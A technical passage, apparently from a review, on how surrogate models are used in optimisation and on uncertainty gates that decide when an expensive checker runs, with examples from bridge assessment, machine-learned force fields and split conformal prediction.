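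A real surrogate's accuracy changes during a run and depends on the scheme that supplies its data, which makes such results hard to interpret. Hanawa and colleagues got around this with an artificial surrogate. To compare two designs, it looks up their true values and then reverses the answer with a fixed probability. An accuracy of 0.5 is a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. The tests covered six functions from the CEC 2015 benchmark in 10 and 30 dimensions, with 2,000 real evaluations and 21 trials each. (The lookups didn't count towards the 2,000.)

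| Accuracy of the surrogate's comparisons | Recommended scheme |
|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.56 | Individual-based |
| 0.57 to 0.99 | Generation-based |
| 1.00 | Pre-selection |

The boundaries are approximate. On one function, generation-based control began to perform best at 0.51, and with a perfect surrogate, pre-selection performed best on only three of the six functions. Still, a surrogate that got four in ten comparisons wrong could usefully guide a search for 30 generations without any real evaluations.

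This result probably overstates how well generation-based control works. The artificial surrogate makes a new random error at each comparison, so a bad design that wins once will probably lose the next time. A real surrogate repeats the same error for the same design, which is how false optima arise. Hanawa and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept accuracy equal across the whole search space. An uncertainty gate depends on some predictions being recognisably worse than others, so their experiment can't show whether uncertainty would have helped.

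### Expected improvement against the plain prediction

Rehbach, Zaefferer and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Improvement versus Predicted Value in Surrogate-Based Optimization*, found that 15 of 24 software packages used expected improvement by default and only three used the plain prediction. They then compared the two rules on the 24 functions of BBOB, a standard benchmark, in 2, 3, 5 and 10 dimensions. They ran both rules on 15 shifted or rotated versions of each function, with the same Gaussian process settings and 300 evaluations.

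With two variables, expected improvement finished significantly ahead on eight functions and the plain prediction on three. With five variables, expected improvement was ahead on three and the plain prediction on up to seven. With ten, the plain prediction was ahead on nine, while expected improvement led on two, and only for part of the run. So with five or more variables, ignoring σ rarely did harm and often helped. The paper's abstract goes further and concludes that the plain prediction does better on most problems of that size, but on most functions the difference wasn't significant.

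Which rule does better also depends on the evaluation budget. With two variables, the plain prediction was ahead for about the first 60 evaluations but then tended to get stuck in local optima, and expected improvement overtook it at about 70. With five variables, expected improvement began to pull ahead on some functions at around 200 evaluations. With ten, it showed no sign of pulling ahead by 300.

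De Ath and colleagues added a nearly greedy rule, which simulates the design with the best prediction nine times out of ten and a random design otherwise. They compared rules on ten functions with one to ten variables, using 250 evaluations and 51 runs. Nearly greedy rules generally did at least as well as expected improvement and confidence bounds, and better as the number of variables grew.

Putting too much weight on σ gave worse results. On one 10-variable function, expected improvement ended at a median distance of 7.2 from the optimum (on a logarithmic scale). The confidence-bound rule ended at 14.5, barely better than the 15.1 from spreading designs evenly without a surrogate. Always simulating the design with the largest σ gave 17.5. De Ath and colleagues suspect that the confidence-bound rule explored too much because its standard schedule puts more weight on σ as the number of dimensions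 grows.

Their practical tests were less clear-cut. For a pipe with ten shape variables, greedy selection, nearly greedy selection and expected improvement were statistically indistinguishable. When a robot had to push an object to an unknown target, with four parameters to set, the greedy rules beat expected improvement. With two robots that could block each other's path, the only clear winner was a rule that explored more, choosing at random among the designs that no other design beat on both prediction and uncertainty.

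A search can also do well with a surrogate that supplies no uncertainty. *Un-evaluated Solutions May Be Valuable in Expensive Optimization* (Hao, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) describes a method that simulates only the best-predicted design in each generation but lets other promising, unchecked designs become parents. The paper compares it with three Bayesian optimisation packages, using 500 evaluations and 30 runs. With 20 variables, only HEBO did better than the method's best version, and with 50 variables that version significantly beat two of the packages. Those two packages used random forests instead of Gaussian processes at 50 variables, to save computation. The methods also generate candidates differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

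### Why greedy selection can win

With many variables, the surrogate is uncertain about almost every design. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1 and the surrogate's length scale is 0.2. With two variables, 300 evenly spread simulations lie about 0.06 apart, and σ is close to zero almost everywhere. With ten variables, 300 random simulations remove only about 0.3% of the prior variance at an average design. Nearly all untested designs have almost the same σ, so σ hardly helps to choose between them, and simulating one barely reduces the uncertainty about the others.

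More computing time doesn't solve this, because search spaces grow faster than budgets, as *Pushing the Limits of the Reactive Affine Shaker Algorithm to Higher Dimensions* (2025) points out. Staying near designs already known to be good makes more sense, because the surrogate has some data there. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, likewise conclude that methods favouring local search suit high dimensions better.

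Greedy selection also explores by accident. Suppose the best drag so far is 10 and the surrogate predicts 8 for a shape whose true drag is 12. Greedy selection simulates that shape, and refitting the surrogate to the result moves the predicted optimum elsewhere. The worse the surrogate, the more often this happens. De Ath and colleagues give this explanation for their results on problems with many variables.

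Rehbach and colleagues measured exploration as the distance from each new design to the nearest one already evaluated. The difference in distance between the two rules shrank as the number of variables grew. On the Rastrigin function, which has a regular grid of local optima, expected improvement chose designs much farther away than the other rule did with two variables, but the distances were about the same with ten.

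This self-correction works only for errors that make a design look too good. As in pre-selection, a good design that is predicted to perform poorly goes unchecked, although the search can still succeed if it finds another good design.

### Where exploration pays

Two of De Ath and colleagues' test functions trap a greedy search. WangFreitas has one variable, a broad local optimum and a narrow global optimum surrounded by flat regions. Cosines has two variables and local optima that can look like the global optimum when the surrogate is inaccurate. The table gives the median distance from the true optimum after 250 evaluations.

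| Selection rule | WangFreitas | Cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread designs, no surrogate | 0.013 | 0.48 |
| Largest σ | 0.010 | 0.46 |
| Expected improvement | 2.00 | 0.000006 |
| Best prediction | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| Best prediction, with 10% random designs | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |

On Cosines, using uncertainty turned a failed search into a successful one. On WangFreitas, expected improvement typically ended as far from the optimum as the greedy rule did. This is probably because the plateaux make the function look smooth, so the surrogate assigns too small a σ to the gap that contains the global optimum. Random designs don't depend on the surrogate, so this error can't keep them away from the gap.

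Even where exploration helps, the posterior may not be the best way to direct it. In *Evolution Control Ensemble Models for Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Algorithms*, Briffoteaux, Ragonnet and colleagues compared 31 selection rules on three 6-dimensional functions, with 50 runs each. They used three Bayesian surrogates: a Gaussian process, a network with Monte Carlo dropout and a network with a Bayesian linear output layer. One rule selected the designs with the largest predicted variance for simulation. Another selected those furthest from any design already simulated, without using the surrogate.

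Distance did better than variance in seven of the nine combinations of function and surrogate. Variance was slightly ahead in one, and in the other neither rule made the top ten. Some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful, but others are large. With the Bayesian output layer on Schwefel, a function with many local optima, the average final objective value was 204 for distance and 344 for variance (lower is better). Expected improvement didn't reach the top ten in any of the nine. Briffoteaux and colleagues had not tuned the surrogates to give reliable variances, so these results are evidence only against σ that hasn't been carefully calibrated.

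The rule that won most often, in four of the nine cases, chose points by distance for the first 75% of the budget and by best prediction after that. Choosing by best prediction throughout won only once, with the Gaussian process on a smooth valley-shaped function. That rule missed the top ten with every surrogate on Schwefel and on a noisy version of Rastrigin.

Greedy selection did worst on a problem with a hard constraint. Briffoteaux and colleagues looked for 16 age-specific reductions in social contact that would minimise COVID-19 deaths in a simulation of Spain while still reaching herd immunity. Any plan that missed herd immunity received a penalty of eight billion deaths, which puts a cliff into the function that a smooth surrogate can hardly fit. Averaged over 25 runs with a dropout network as the surrogate, the results were:

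| Rule | Average deaths under the best plan found |
|---|---|
| Distance first, then a mix, then best prediction | 13,936 |
| No surrogate | 15,025 |
| Distance only | 17,229 |
| Variance only | 19,262 |
| Best prediction only | 23,265 |

Of the nine surrogate-based rules tested, only the one at the top of the table beat the search without a surrogate. Exploration reduced the damage from a poor surrogate, but in most cases not using that surrogate would have been better.

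Noisy readings from the checker create a different need for exploration. The best reading may just be a lucky one, so the engineer may prefer to recommend the design with the best posterior mean. An error in the posterior mean anywhere in the search space can then make the wrong design look best. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) shows that guarantees for such a recommendation require the posterior to narrow across the whole space, which takes enough exploration throughout the search. Replacing a fixed share of the chosen designs with random ones provides that exploration with almost no extra computation.

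### Do Bayesian neural networks choose better?

Expected improvement depends on the quality of σ, so a better surrogate might make it more useful. But in *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) found no compelling evidence that neural networks or other complex surrogates beat a well-implemented Gaussian process on problems with many continuous variables. Their benchmark has six problems with 60 to 6,392 variables, and most methods had 1,000 rounds of evaluation in each of 20 runs. The strongest Gaussian process baseline did at least as well as an infinitely wide Bayesian neural network, and sometimes considerably better.

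Li, Rudner and Wilson reported in 2024 that Bayesian neural networks could match Gaussian processes, but they used an older and much weaker Gaussian process implementation. Results also depend on the choice of test problems. In *BO-Arena*, a different method won by a wide margin on each of three synthetic functions.

*Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage* (2025) found a similar result in a more applied comparison, which tested neural surrogates on schedules for injecting carbon dioxide underground. The Gaussian process had the best average performance in the second of the paper's two case studies, which had four objectives.

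The strong baseline in *BO-Arena* uses a logarithmic form of expected improvement, which includes σ, so rules that include σ can work with thousands of variables. The baseline depends on a prior that makes length scales grow with the square root of the number of variables. Two random designs in a space of 1,000 variables, each running from 0 to 1, are about 13 units apart. With a length scale of 1, their correlation is about $e^{-83}$, so the result at one is practically no help in predicting the result at the other. Longer length scales raise the correlation enough for one result to help predict the other.

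Papenmeier and colleagues attribute many failures in high dimensions to a related problem, in which poor starting values leave the fitting procedure with almost no gradient to follow. Expected improvement may therefore have lost some of the earlier comparisons because the surrogates were badly fitted. *BO-Arena* can't be used to test this, because it includes no rule that uses the prediction alone.

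The same prior can make length scales too long, which would lead a gate with a fixed threshold to accept more wrong predictions. A search can tolerate this because it simulates every design it proposes.

### Good designs from poor surrogates

All these comparisons measure the quality of the best design found, which can be high even if the surrogate is wrong almost everywhere else. In an extreme example, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, replaced the usual surrogate with Bayesian linear regression, after mapping the designs onto a sphere to stop the search from running to the edges of the space. The method matched the best existing ones on problems with 60 to about 6,000 variables. But a linear model can fit a curved function only locally, so its predictions for that function can be badly wrong far from the current search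 area.

*BO-Arena* includes a similar case. In searches with about 20,000 evaluations, Doumont and colleagues fitted the Gaussian process to only the latest 100. This was competitive with a much more complex method built for large datasets.

Rehbach and colleagues warn that a surrogate trained on data from a greedy search may represent the whole process poorly, even if the search found a good solution. Suppose a search uses a surrogate to score 10,000 wing shapes, simulates 150 of them and keeps the best. Errors in the other 9,850 predictions matter only if they cause the search to overlook a better shape. If a gate had accepted those predictions as answers, every wrong one would be a miss.

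## How well does the gate work on familiar inputs?

Uncertainty gates can keep errors rare on familiar inputs, but usually only after someone has corrected the scale of the uncertainty. In *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared gates that called the trusted checker about equally often. One with corrected uncertainty accepted 227 answers with no misses, while one with uncorrected uncertainty accepted 230 with 70 misses.

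Such counts are scarce because they require the checker's answer for inputs that the gate accepted. Bridge assessment and molecular simulation still give a fair picture of how gates perform, because in both fields a surrogate's uncertainty actually decides whether the checker runs.

### Sorting bridges

Many of Switzerland's railway bridges are simple frames of reinforced concrete, and a considerable share of the country's infrastructure is nearing the end of its planned service life. Engineers first assess a bridge with a simplified, cautious method. If the bridge fails, they can commission a detailed simulation called a non-linear finite element analysis, which may reveal spare strength. One run takes about 25 minutes, but most of the cost lies in building a validated digital model of each bridge by hand.

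Kuhn, Bischof and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Surrogates for Risk-Aware Pre-Assessment of Aging Bridge Portfolios*, trained surrogates to predict the result of the detailed simulation. That result is a compliance factor, the bridge's resistance divided by the demand that the building code places on it, so a factor of 1 or more passes. There are three such factors: bending as limited by the reinforcing steel, bending as limited by the concrete, and shear. The training data came from about 11,000 simulations of virtual bridges with dimensions typical of the railway's inventory, and many of these had factors close to 1. A variational Bayesian network for each factor supplies μ and σ, which determine the bridge's colour:

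| Colour | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Red | μ < 1 | Detailed analysis immediately |
| Orange | μ > 1, but μ − 2κσ < 1 | Detailed analysis recommended |
| Green | μ − 2κσ ≥ 1 | No further analysis for now |

The constant κ corrects the scale of σ. The condition for green is a one-sided version of the margin rule with $U \geq 2$, so a bridge exactly on the line between green and orange has a modelled 2.3% chance of failing. Unlike the plain margin rule, this one depends on which side of the limit the prediction is on, so a bridge predicted to fail goes to the checker however small its σ is.

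The next table gives κ and the errors on held-out simulations with a true factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The last column gives the probability that a bridge on the green line would fail if the engineers had left κ out, assuming the corrected σ is right and errors are normally distributed.

| Factor | Root-mean-square error | Average percentage error | κ | Chance of failing on the green line without κ |
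|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bending, steel | 0.10 | 4.8% | 1.3 | 6% |
| Bending, concrete | 0.40 | 37.5% | 1.7 | 12% |
| Shear | 0.60 | 46.7% | 2.8 | 24% |

Kuhn and colleagues call the raw uncertainties "mildly overconfident", but a gate needs the shear correction, because without it the real risk on the green line would be ten times the intended risk. They chose each κ on validation data, and the corrected intervals were slightly too wide on the held-out data, which is safer than too narrow. But a single constant can only make the intervals right on average. The 2.3% is least trustworthy for shear, the factor with the largest errors, because shear failure depends on abrupt local effects and its errors fit a normal distribution less well than those of the other factors.

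An inaccurate surrogate mostly leads to extra checks if its σ reflects the size of its errors. If the corrected σ were about as large as the typical error, a shear prediction would have to reach 2.2 before the bridge turned green, compared with 1.2 for steel.

Kuhn and colleagues also tried the tool on a real railway underpass. The surrogate predicted with high confidence that the underpass would pass in bending, but its prediction for shear was uncertain, so the tool rated the underpass orange. The detailed analysis then showed that the underpass complied. The simplified method would have led to strengthening, and Swiss Federal Railways estimates that avoiding this saved about $370,000.

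A miss would be a bridge rated green that fails the detailed analysis. The gate sent the underpass to the checker, so it could not have been a miss whatever the analysis showed, and this success doesn't measure the miss rate. Kuhn and colleagues don't report how many misses, if any, occurred. Misses could be counted in their held-out simulations, but that count would describe virtual bridges clustered around the limit, not the railway's real bridges. ETH Zurich's *Artificial intelligence helps with the design and maintenance of bridges* describes the tool as an initial prototype.

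### Calling quantum mechanics during a simulation

A molecular dynamics program simulates the motion of atoms in steps of a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), and each step requires the force on every atom. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, computes these forces accurately but is far too slow for millions of steps. A machine-learned force field is a surrogate that predicts them thousands of times faster.

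An on-the-fly force field learns while the simulation runs. Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse (2019), in *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation*, built such a method into VASP, a program for quantum-mechanical calculations. It works like this:

1. The surrogate, a Bayesian linear regression on descriptions of each atom's surroundings, predicts the forces and a Bayesian error for each of them.
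2. If the program ran DFT within the last ten steps, it skips DFT. Otherwise it compares the largest Bayesian error on any atom with a threshold.
3. If the error is above the threshold, the program runs DFT and stores the result.
4. After about five new results, or sooner if the Bayesian error reaches twice the threshold, the program refits the surrogate.
5. The program moves the atoms, using the DFT forces if it judged the surrogate unreliable and the predicted forces otherwise. It then returns to step 1.

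The program sets the threshold automatically, starting at zero, so it calls DFT often at first. After each refit, it records the largest Bayesian error at the next step, which is about as low as the current surrogate can get. The threshold becomes the average of the last ten such values, provided they are similar. A constant mistake in the scale of σ cancels out because it affects both the threshold and the Bayesian error compared with it. The drawback is that the threshold doesn't correspond to any particular error in the forces.

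In simulations of aluminium, silicon, germanium, tin and magnesium oxide, the program skipped more than 99% of the DFT calculations. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) gives the same figure for later uses of the method, including catalyst nanoparticles and a metal hydride. The percentage alone is little evidence of how well the gate works, because atoms barely move from one step to the next. A program that ran DFT every 200 steps, regardless of uncertainty, would skip 99.5%.

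Jinnouchi and colleagues tested whether the accepted forces were good enough by computing melting points. They took 500 to 1,000 structures from the finished simulations, ran DFT on them and corrected each melting point for the surrogate's errors. Across 17 combinations of material and DFT variant, the corrections ranged from 0 to 91 K. The largest raised one of silicon's computed melting points from 1,207 K to 1,298 K, although its stated uncertainty was only 5 K. The 5 K covered random variation in the simulation but not errors in the force field. Even small energy errors can shift a melting point if they differ systematically between the solid and the liquid.

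### What a looser threshold costs

Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, varied the threshold in a simulation of 128 lithium atoms. Their gate uses a geometric measure instead of a Bayesian one. It expresses each new structure as a weighted combination of selected training structures, and the largest weight in absolute value is the extrapolation grade γ. A grade of at most 1 means the surrogate is interpolating. Like a Gaussian process's σ with fixed kernel settings, γ depends only on where the training data are, not on the DFT results. The two kinds of measure are closely related. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) cites work in which the largest deviation within an ensemble of models correlated fully with this criterion.

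| Threshold on γ | DFT calculations | Root-mean-square force error (eV/Å) | Largest force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the DFT calculations by 89%. The root-mean-square error barely increased, but the largest error more than doubled. An engineer with a tolerance of 0.2 eV/Å would have had no misses at a threshold of 1 and at least one at 11. The largest error is a noisy measure because it comes from a single structure, which may be why it is lower at a threshold of 2 than at 1.1. Podryabinkin and Shapeev recommend values between 2 and 11.

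They also compared the gate with a fixed schedule at lithium's melting temperature. With a force field that never updated, the simulation broke down about every 15 picoseconds, when atoms moved impossibly close together (within 1.5 Å). Running DFT every 100 steps and retraining extended this to 150 picoseconds but took 1,500 additional DFT calculations. With the gate, the simulation ran for half a microsecond without breaking down and needed only about 50 additional calculations. This is strong evidence that running DFT when the model is uncertain can work better than running it on a fixed schedule. However, the test only detects these gross failures, and a force can be wrong by more than the tolerance long before atoms get that close.

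### Counting the misses

Kang, Wan and colleagues ran DFT on all 302 steps of a simulation of one water molecule, so they could count every miss, defined as an accepted step with an error above 0.25 eV/Å on any atom. The surrogate was a committee of four networks, and each gate had its own committee, trained on the DFT results that gate requested.

| Gate | DFT calls | Routing rate | Misses | Miss rate |
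|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected disagreement | 75 | 24.8% | 0 | 0% |
| Every fourth step | 76 | 25.2% | 21 | 7.0% |
| Raw disagreement, looser threshold | 72 | 23.8% | 70 | 23.2% |
| Raw disagreement, strict threshold | 112 | 37.1% | 0 | 0% |

The looser gate on raw disagreement did much worse than a fixed schedule that didn't use uncertainty. The corrected gate converts disagreement into an estimated force error, using the errors measured at earlier calls. Some of the difference probably comes from training, since each gate also determined its committee's training data.

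With a strict threshold, raw disagreement could also avoid all misses, but it took 49% more DFT calls than the corrected version. Kang, Wan and colleagues tested 14 thresholds on raw disagreement and could identify the strict one as safe only because they had DFT results for every step. An engineer without those results would not have known which threshold to choose.

The test is small. If the 227 accepted steps were independent, zero misses would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.3%. But successive steps of one trajectory are strongly related, so they provide less evidence than 227 independent steps would.

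Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (2025), in *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, tested a Bayesian gate on larger systems. They start from a foundation model, a network already trained on a large database of materials or molecules. They assume in their prior that the right weights lie close to the existing ones. After each DFT call, the program draws eight networks from the updated posterior and measures how much they disagree. It runs DFT whenever it estimates a more than 5% chance that the error exceeds a chosen limit.

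In a simulation of an ethanol molecule with an error limit of 0.5 kcal/mol, the gate called DFT 65 times. The surrogate's error exceeded the limit in three of these cases, so the other 62 calls were unnecessary as checks, although they still helped train the networks. Rensmeyer and colleagues then ran DFT on 150 random structures from the simulation and found one with an error above the limit. With a sample of that size, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 3.7%.

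For lanthanum manganite, a crystal that changes structure when heated, they rechecked 1,800 structures, and 3.2% exceeded the limit of 6 kcal/mol. They had deliberately included some structures with a high σ, so this may overstate the rate for the whole simulation. Error generally rose with σ, but some structures had a low σ and a large error, and a gate on σ can't catch those. In a third material, calcium zirconium sulfide, typical errors were about twice the disagreement between the networks, so the raw uncertainty needed a correction, as it did for the bridges.

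### Rare events

Brief, unusual events hardly affect the average error but can determine the result of a simulation. Rensmeyer and colleagues found that their gate called DFT more often during such events. Ethanol occasionally flips between two mirror-image forms. During the first three picoseconds, these flips took up about 5% of the time but accounted for 16% of the DFT calls. In calcium zirconium sulfide, calls were 56% more frequent around the times when a proton jumped between sulfur atoms.

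Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, show how easily ordinary testing overlooks such events. They trained force fields for 112 materials without a gate. All had very low average errors on test data, but ten went wrong in regions that the training data didn't cover. In DFT simulations of copper iodide, defects sometimes form spontaneously, which lowers the thermal conductivity by a factor of 3.5. A force field trained on a run without such a defect produced none in 30 one-nanosecond simulations. In silver gallium selenide, the force field instead created a defect that DFT rules out.

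Sending doubtful structures to DFT over several rounds fixed the errors for both materials, but only if the simulation reached the critical structures. Kang, Purcell and colleagues tried three measures of uncertainty for silver gallium selenide. The false defect never appeared in the runs guided by two of them, so the program never corrected it. The defect did appear with the third measure, and correcting it raised the average test error.

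The surrogate's forces move the atoms in these simulations, so they partly determine its future inputs. If the surrogate overestimates the energy barrier to a real event, the simulation may never reach that event, in which case the gate can't send it to the checker.

A gate also needs more than Bayesian error when the surrogate is too simple for the material. Callsen, Lee and Chou (2026), in *Dynamically training machine-learning-based force fields for strongly anharmonic materials*, studied materials including tin selenide, whose atoms vibrate very differently from weights on ideal springs. Their program runs DFT when the Bayesian error exceeds three times its recent average. After 500 picoseconds, the training sets contained 81 structures for boron arsenide, 60 for silicon and 314 for tin selenide. VASP's rule needed 105 structures for boron arsenide to reach the same Bayesian error because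 it picks up more redundant ones. But if uncertainty grows slowly enough, the running average grows with it and the program never calls DFT.

| Material | Average Bayesian error (meV/Å) | Root-mean-square error against DFT (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Boron arsenide | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Silicon | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| Tin selenide | 6.2 | 31.5 |

The true errors were 3.5 to 5 times as large as the Bayesian estimates. Most of the gap comes from behavior that the force field's formula can't express, however much data it is fitted to. The regression treats this part of the error as noise of equal size for every structure, so the noise term can't help a gate choose which structures to check. When Callsen and colleagues removed some terms from the formula for boron arsenide, the error rose by about half, and false defects appeared that made large simulations fail.

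### The missing labels

A gate's own records can't show its miss rate. In the earlier example of 100 inputs, the gate accepted 80 answers and sent 20 inputs to the checker, which found seven errors. The log includes all of these numbers, but it doesn't show that three of the 80 accepted answers were wrong, because nobody checked them. Judging by the log alone, the number of misses could be anything from zero to 80.

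The errors found at the checker don't show how many the gate missed. Those inputs were sent to the checker because they were doubtful, so they should contain more errors than the rest. How many more depends on how well the uncertainty ranks errors, which is what an engineer would need to find out. An overconfident gate can look better than a good one because it calls the checker less often and so finds fewer errors. On the water molecule, the gates with 75 and 72 calls would have had similar routing rates in their logs, but one had no misses and the other had 70.

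Correcting σ during use has the same problem. Rensmeyer and colleagues point out that an on-the-fly simulation has no validation set, so the program can estimate the correction only from inputs that the gate sent to DFT. If the corrected σ becomes too small, the gate stops making the DFT calls that would reveal the error. Their method therefore starts with uncertainties that are deliberately too large and lowers them as results come in. This makes the failure less likely, but detecting it still requires labels for accepted inputs, from random checks or a separate test.

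A held-out test therefore needs the checker's answer for every input, especially those the gate would accept. The inputs should come from the setting where the gate will be used. For a force field, these are structures from simulations that the surrogate itself drives, and for bridges, a random sample of the actual portfolio. Chepkasov and colleagues warn that structures a gate picked for training don't represent the intended use and can bias accuracy estimates, so they are unsuitable for the test. The data used to choose κ or the threshold are also unsuitable, since the engineer has already fitted the gate to them.

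An engineer has to fix the tolerance in advance and should count the accepted answers that fall outside it, since an average error can hide them. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong requires about 300 independent accepted answers with no errors. In molecular simulations, independence requires drawing structures from many separate runs or from widely spaced moments. It is also useful to compare the gate with a fixed schedule that calls the checker the same number of times.

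If a rare event takes up one step in a thousand, a random sample of 300 steps has a 74% chance of containing none of those steps. The test should therefore include extra examples of known rare events, and misses among them should be reported separately so that the extra examples don't distort the overall rate.

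## What can be guaranteed about errors that are never checked?

With a few hundred labelled examples, an engineer can set a gate so that its expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit, even if the surrogate is poor and its uncertainty has the wrong scale. The guarantee holds only if future inputs resemble the labelled ones. The miss rate is also measured over all inputs, so errors can be much more common among the accepted answers.

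### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any measure of doubt into intervals that contain the true value at a chosen rate. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, does this with labelled cases that the surrogate did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general recipe, and Tan, Rangwala and Maddix (2026), in *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing*, use it to build a gate. With μ, σ and the limit τ as in the margin rule, the gate works like this:

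1. The engineer finishes training the surrogate and freezes it.
2. The trusted checker runs on $n$ fresh inputs, the calibration set.
3. Each of these inputs gets a score, which is the surrogate's error in units of its stated uncertainty: $s_i = |y_i - \mu(x_i)|/\sigma(x_i)$.
4. The engineer chooses an error level α, such as 0.1, and sorts the scores. The $k$-th smallest becomes the multiplier $\hat q$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
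5. For a new input, the interval runs from $\mu - \hat q\sigma$ to $\mu + \hat q\sigma$.
6. If the interval contains τ, the gate sends the input to the checker. Otherwise it accepts the surrogate's label.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. With eight cases, $k$ would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the interval is infinitely wide and the gate sends everything to the checker. At α = 0.01, a finite interval requires at least 99 cases.

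The last step uses the margin rule with a cut-off taken from measured errors instead of the normal distribution. The earlier surrogate with the overlong length scale gave a σ of 0.32 for errors with a standard deviation of 0.86. If all the calibration cases had this mismatch, a large calibration set would give a multiplier of about 5.2 for 95% intervals, instead of the usual 1.96.

### Why the limit holds

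The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence $(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$ as exchangeable if it has the same joint distribution as every reordering of it, so its values are equally likely to appear in any order. Examples include independent draws from one source and a random sample taken without replacement from a finite list, such as a railway's inventory of bridges.

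If the new input and the $n$ calibration cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new input's unobserved score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all $n+1$ scores. It is at most $\hat q$ exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower, which has probability $k/(n+1)$. Because of the rounding in step 4, this is at least $1-\alpha$, and so is the probability that the interval contains the true value.

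For a miss to occur, the gate must accept a wrong label. It accepts only if the whole interval lies on one side of τ. If the true value were inside that interval, it would be on the same side and the label would be right. Every miss therefore requires a true value outside its interval:

$$P(\text{miss}) \le P(y \text{ outside the interval}) \le \alpha$$

The argument doesn't require a normal distribution, a sensible prior or an accurate surrogate. A good posterior still helps, because it makes the intervals shorter. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that uses the posterior predictive density as the score. Under certain technical assumptions, it gives the smallest prediction sets on average of any conformal method with the same coverage. If σ were random noise, the limit would still hold, but the intervals would be too wide to save much work.

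Exchangeability fails for many of the cases engineers have at hand, such as early steps of a molecular simulation that is still changing, or structures that a gate selected as doubtful. Shuffling the old records doesn't help, because the new inputs still come from a different distribution. The guarantee also stops holding if the inputs change after calibration.

The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has just one set, and the coverage it gives may be somewhat higher or lower than the average. For α = 0.1, the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is about three percentage points with 99 cases per set, and about one point with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

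### Six engineering datasets

Any σ that the engineer fixes before calibration gives a valid gate, so the engineer can choose the one that saves the most simulations. Tan and colleagues do this with Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing (TACR). An interval far from the limit can be wide and still stay on one side of it, but an interval close to the limit has to be narrow, or the input goes to the simulator.

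TACR first trains the surrogate alone. It then adds a small network that outputs σ and trains the two together, penalizing wide intervals up to 17 times as heavily near the limit as far from it. Finally, it calibrates on held-out cases.

The tests used α = 0.1 and six datasets: wiring congestion on computer chips (CircuitNet), flow governed by Darcy's law, the lift of airfoils (AirfRANS), the drag of simple blunt bodies (AhmedML) and of cars (ShapeNet-Car), and the peak stress in beams. For each dataset, the limit was the 70th percentile of the values in the training data. The table compares TACR with constant-width intervals and with a deep ensemble of five networks. Each cell gives the routing rate, then the miss rate.

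| Dataset | Constant width | Deep ensemble | TACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitNet | 46.4% / 0.37% | 50.5% / 0.12% | 11.6% / 0.44% |
| Darcy Flow | 14.8% / 0.03% | 8.3% / 0.00% | 12.7% / 0.06% |
| AirfRANS | 19.8% / 0.20% | 28.0% / 0.00% | 7.4% / 0.40% |
| AhmedML | 31.7% / 1.98% | 29.7% / 2.97% | 25.7% / 2.38% |
| ShapeNet-Car | 46.4% / 0.78% | 48.6% / 0.56% | 34.7% / 0.56% |
| Beams | 9.4% / 0.20% | 14.2% / 0.25% | 5.7% / 0.60% |

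All the miss rates are far below 10%. The highest are on AhmedML, which has only 101 test shapes, so each miss adds about one percentage point.

On four of the six datasets, the ensemble sent more inputs to the simulator than constant-width intervals did. Constant width is still a useful rule because it selects the inputs with predictions closest to the limit. Disagreement within an ensemble improves on that only if it ranks errors well. The rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.70 on Darcy Flow, where the ensemble had the lowest routing rate of any method, but only 0.29 on CircuitNet. However, a σ can be useful even if it tends to be smaller where errors are larger. On Darcy Flow, TACR's σ had a correlation of −0.31 with the error, yet TACR routed fewer inputs than constant width and had almost no misses.

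Most of TACR's large gain on CircuitNet came from better predictions. Its surrogate's average error in the quantity that decides the label was 0.0024, compared with 0.0082 for the constant-width method. When Tan and colleagues gave both methods the same frozen surrogate, TACR reduced routing only from 46.4% to 43.0%. In the same test on the beams, TACR reduced routing from 9.3% to 6.1%, so most of the gain there came from where it placed its narrow intervals.

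### All inputs or accepted answers

The limit applies to misses as a share of all inputs. Suppose a gate with α = 0.1 sends 80 of 100 inputs to the checker. The limit allows ten misses, all of them among the 20 accepted answers, so half of the answers people rely on could be wrong. In general, the error rate among accepted answers can be as high as α divided by the share of inputs the gate accepts.

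The rates that Tan and colleagues observed were much lower than this:

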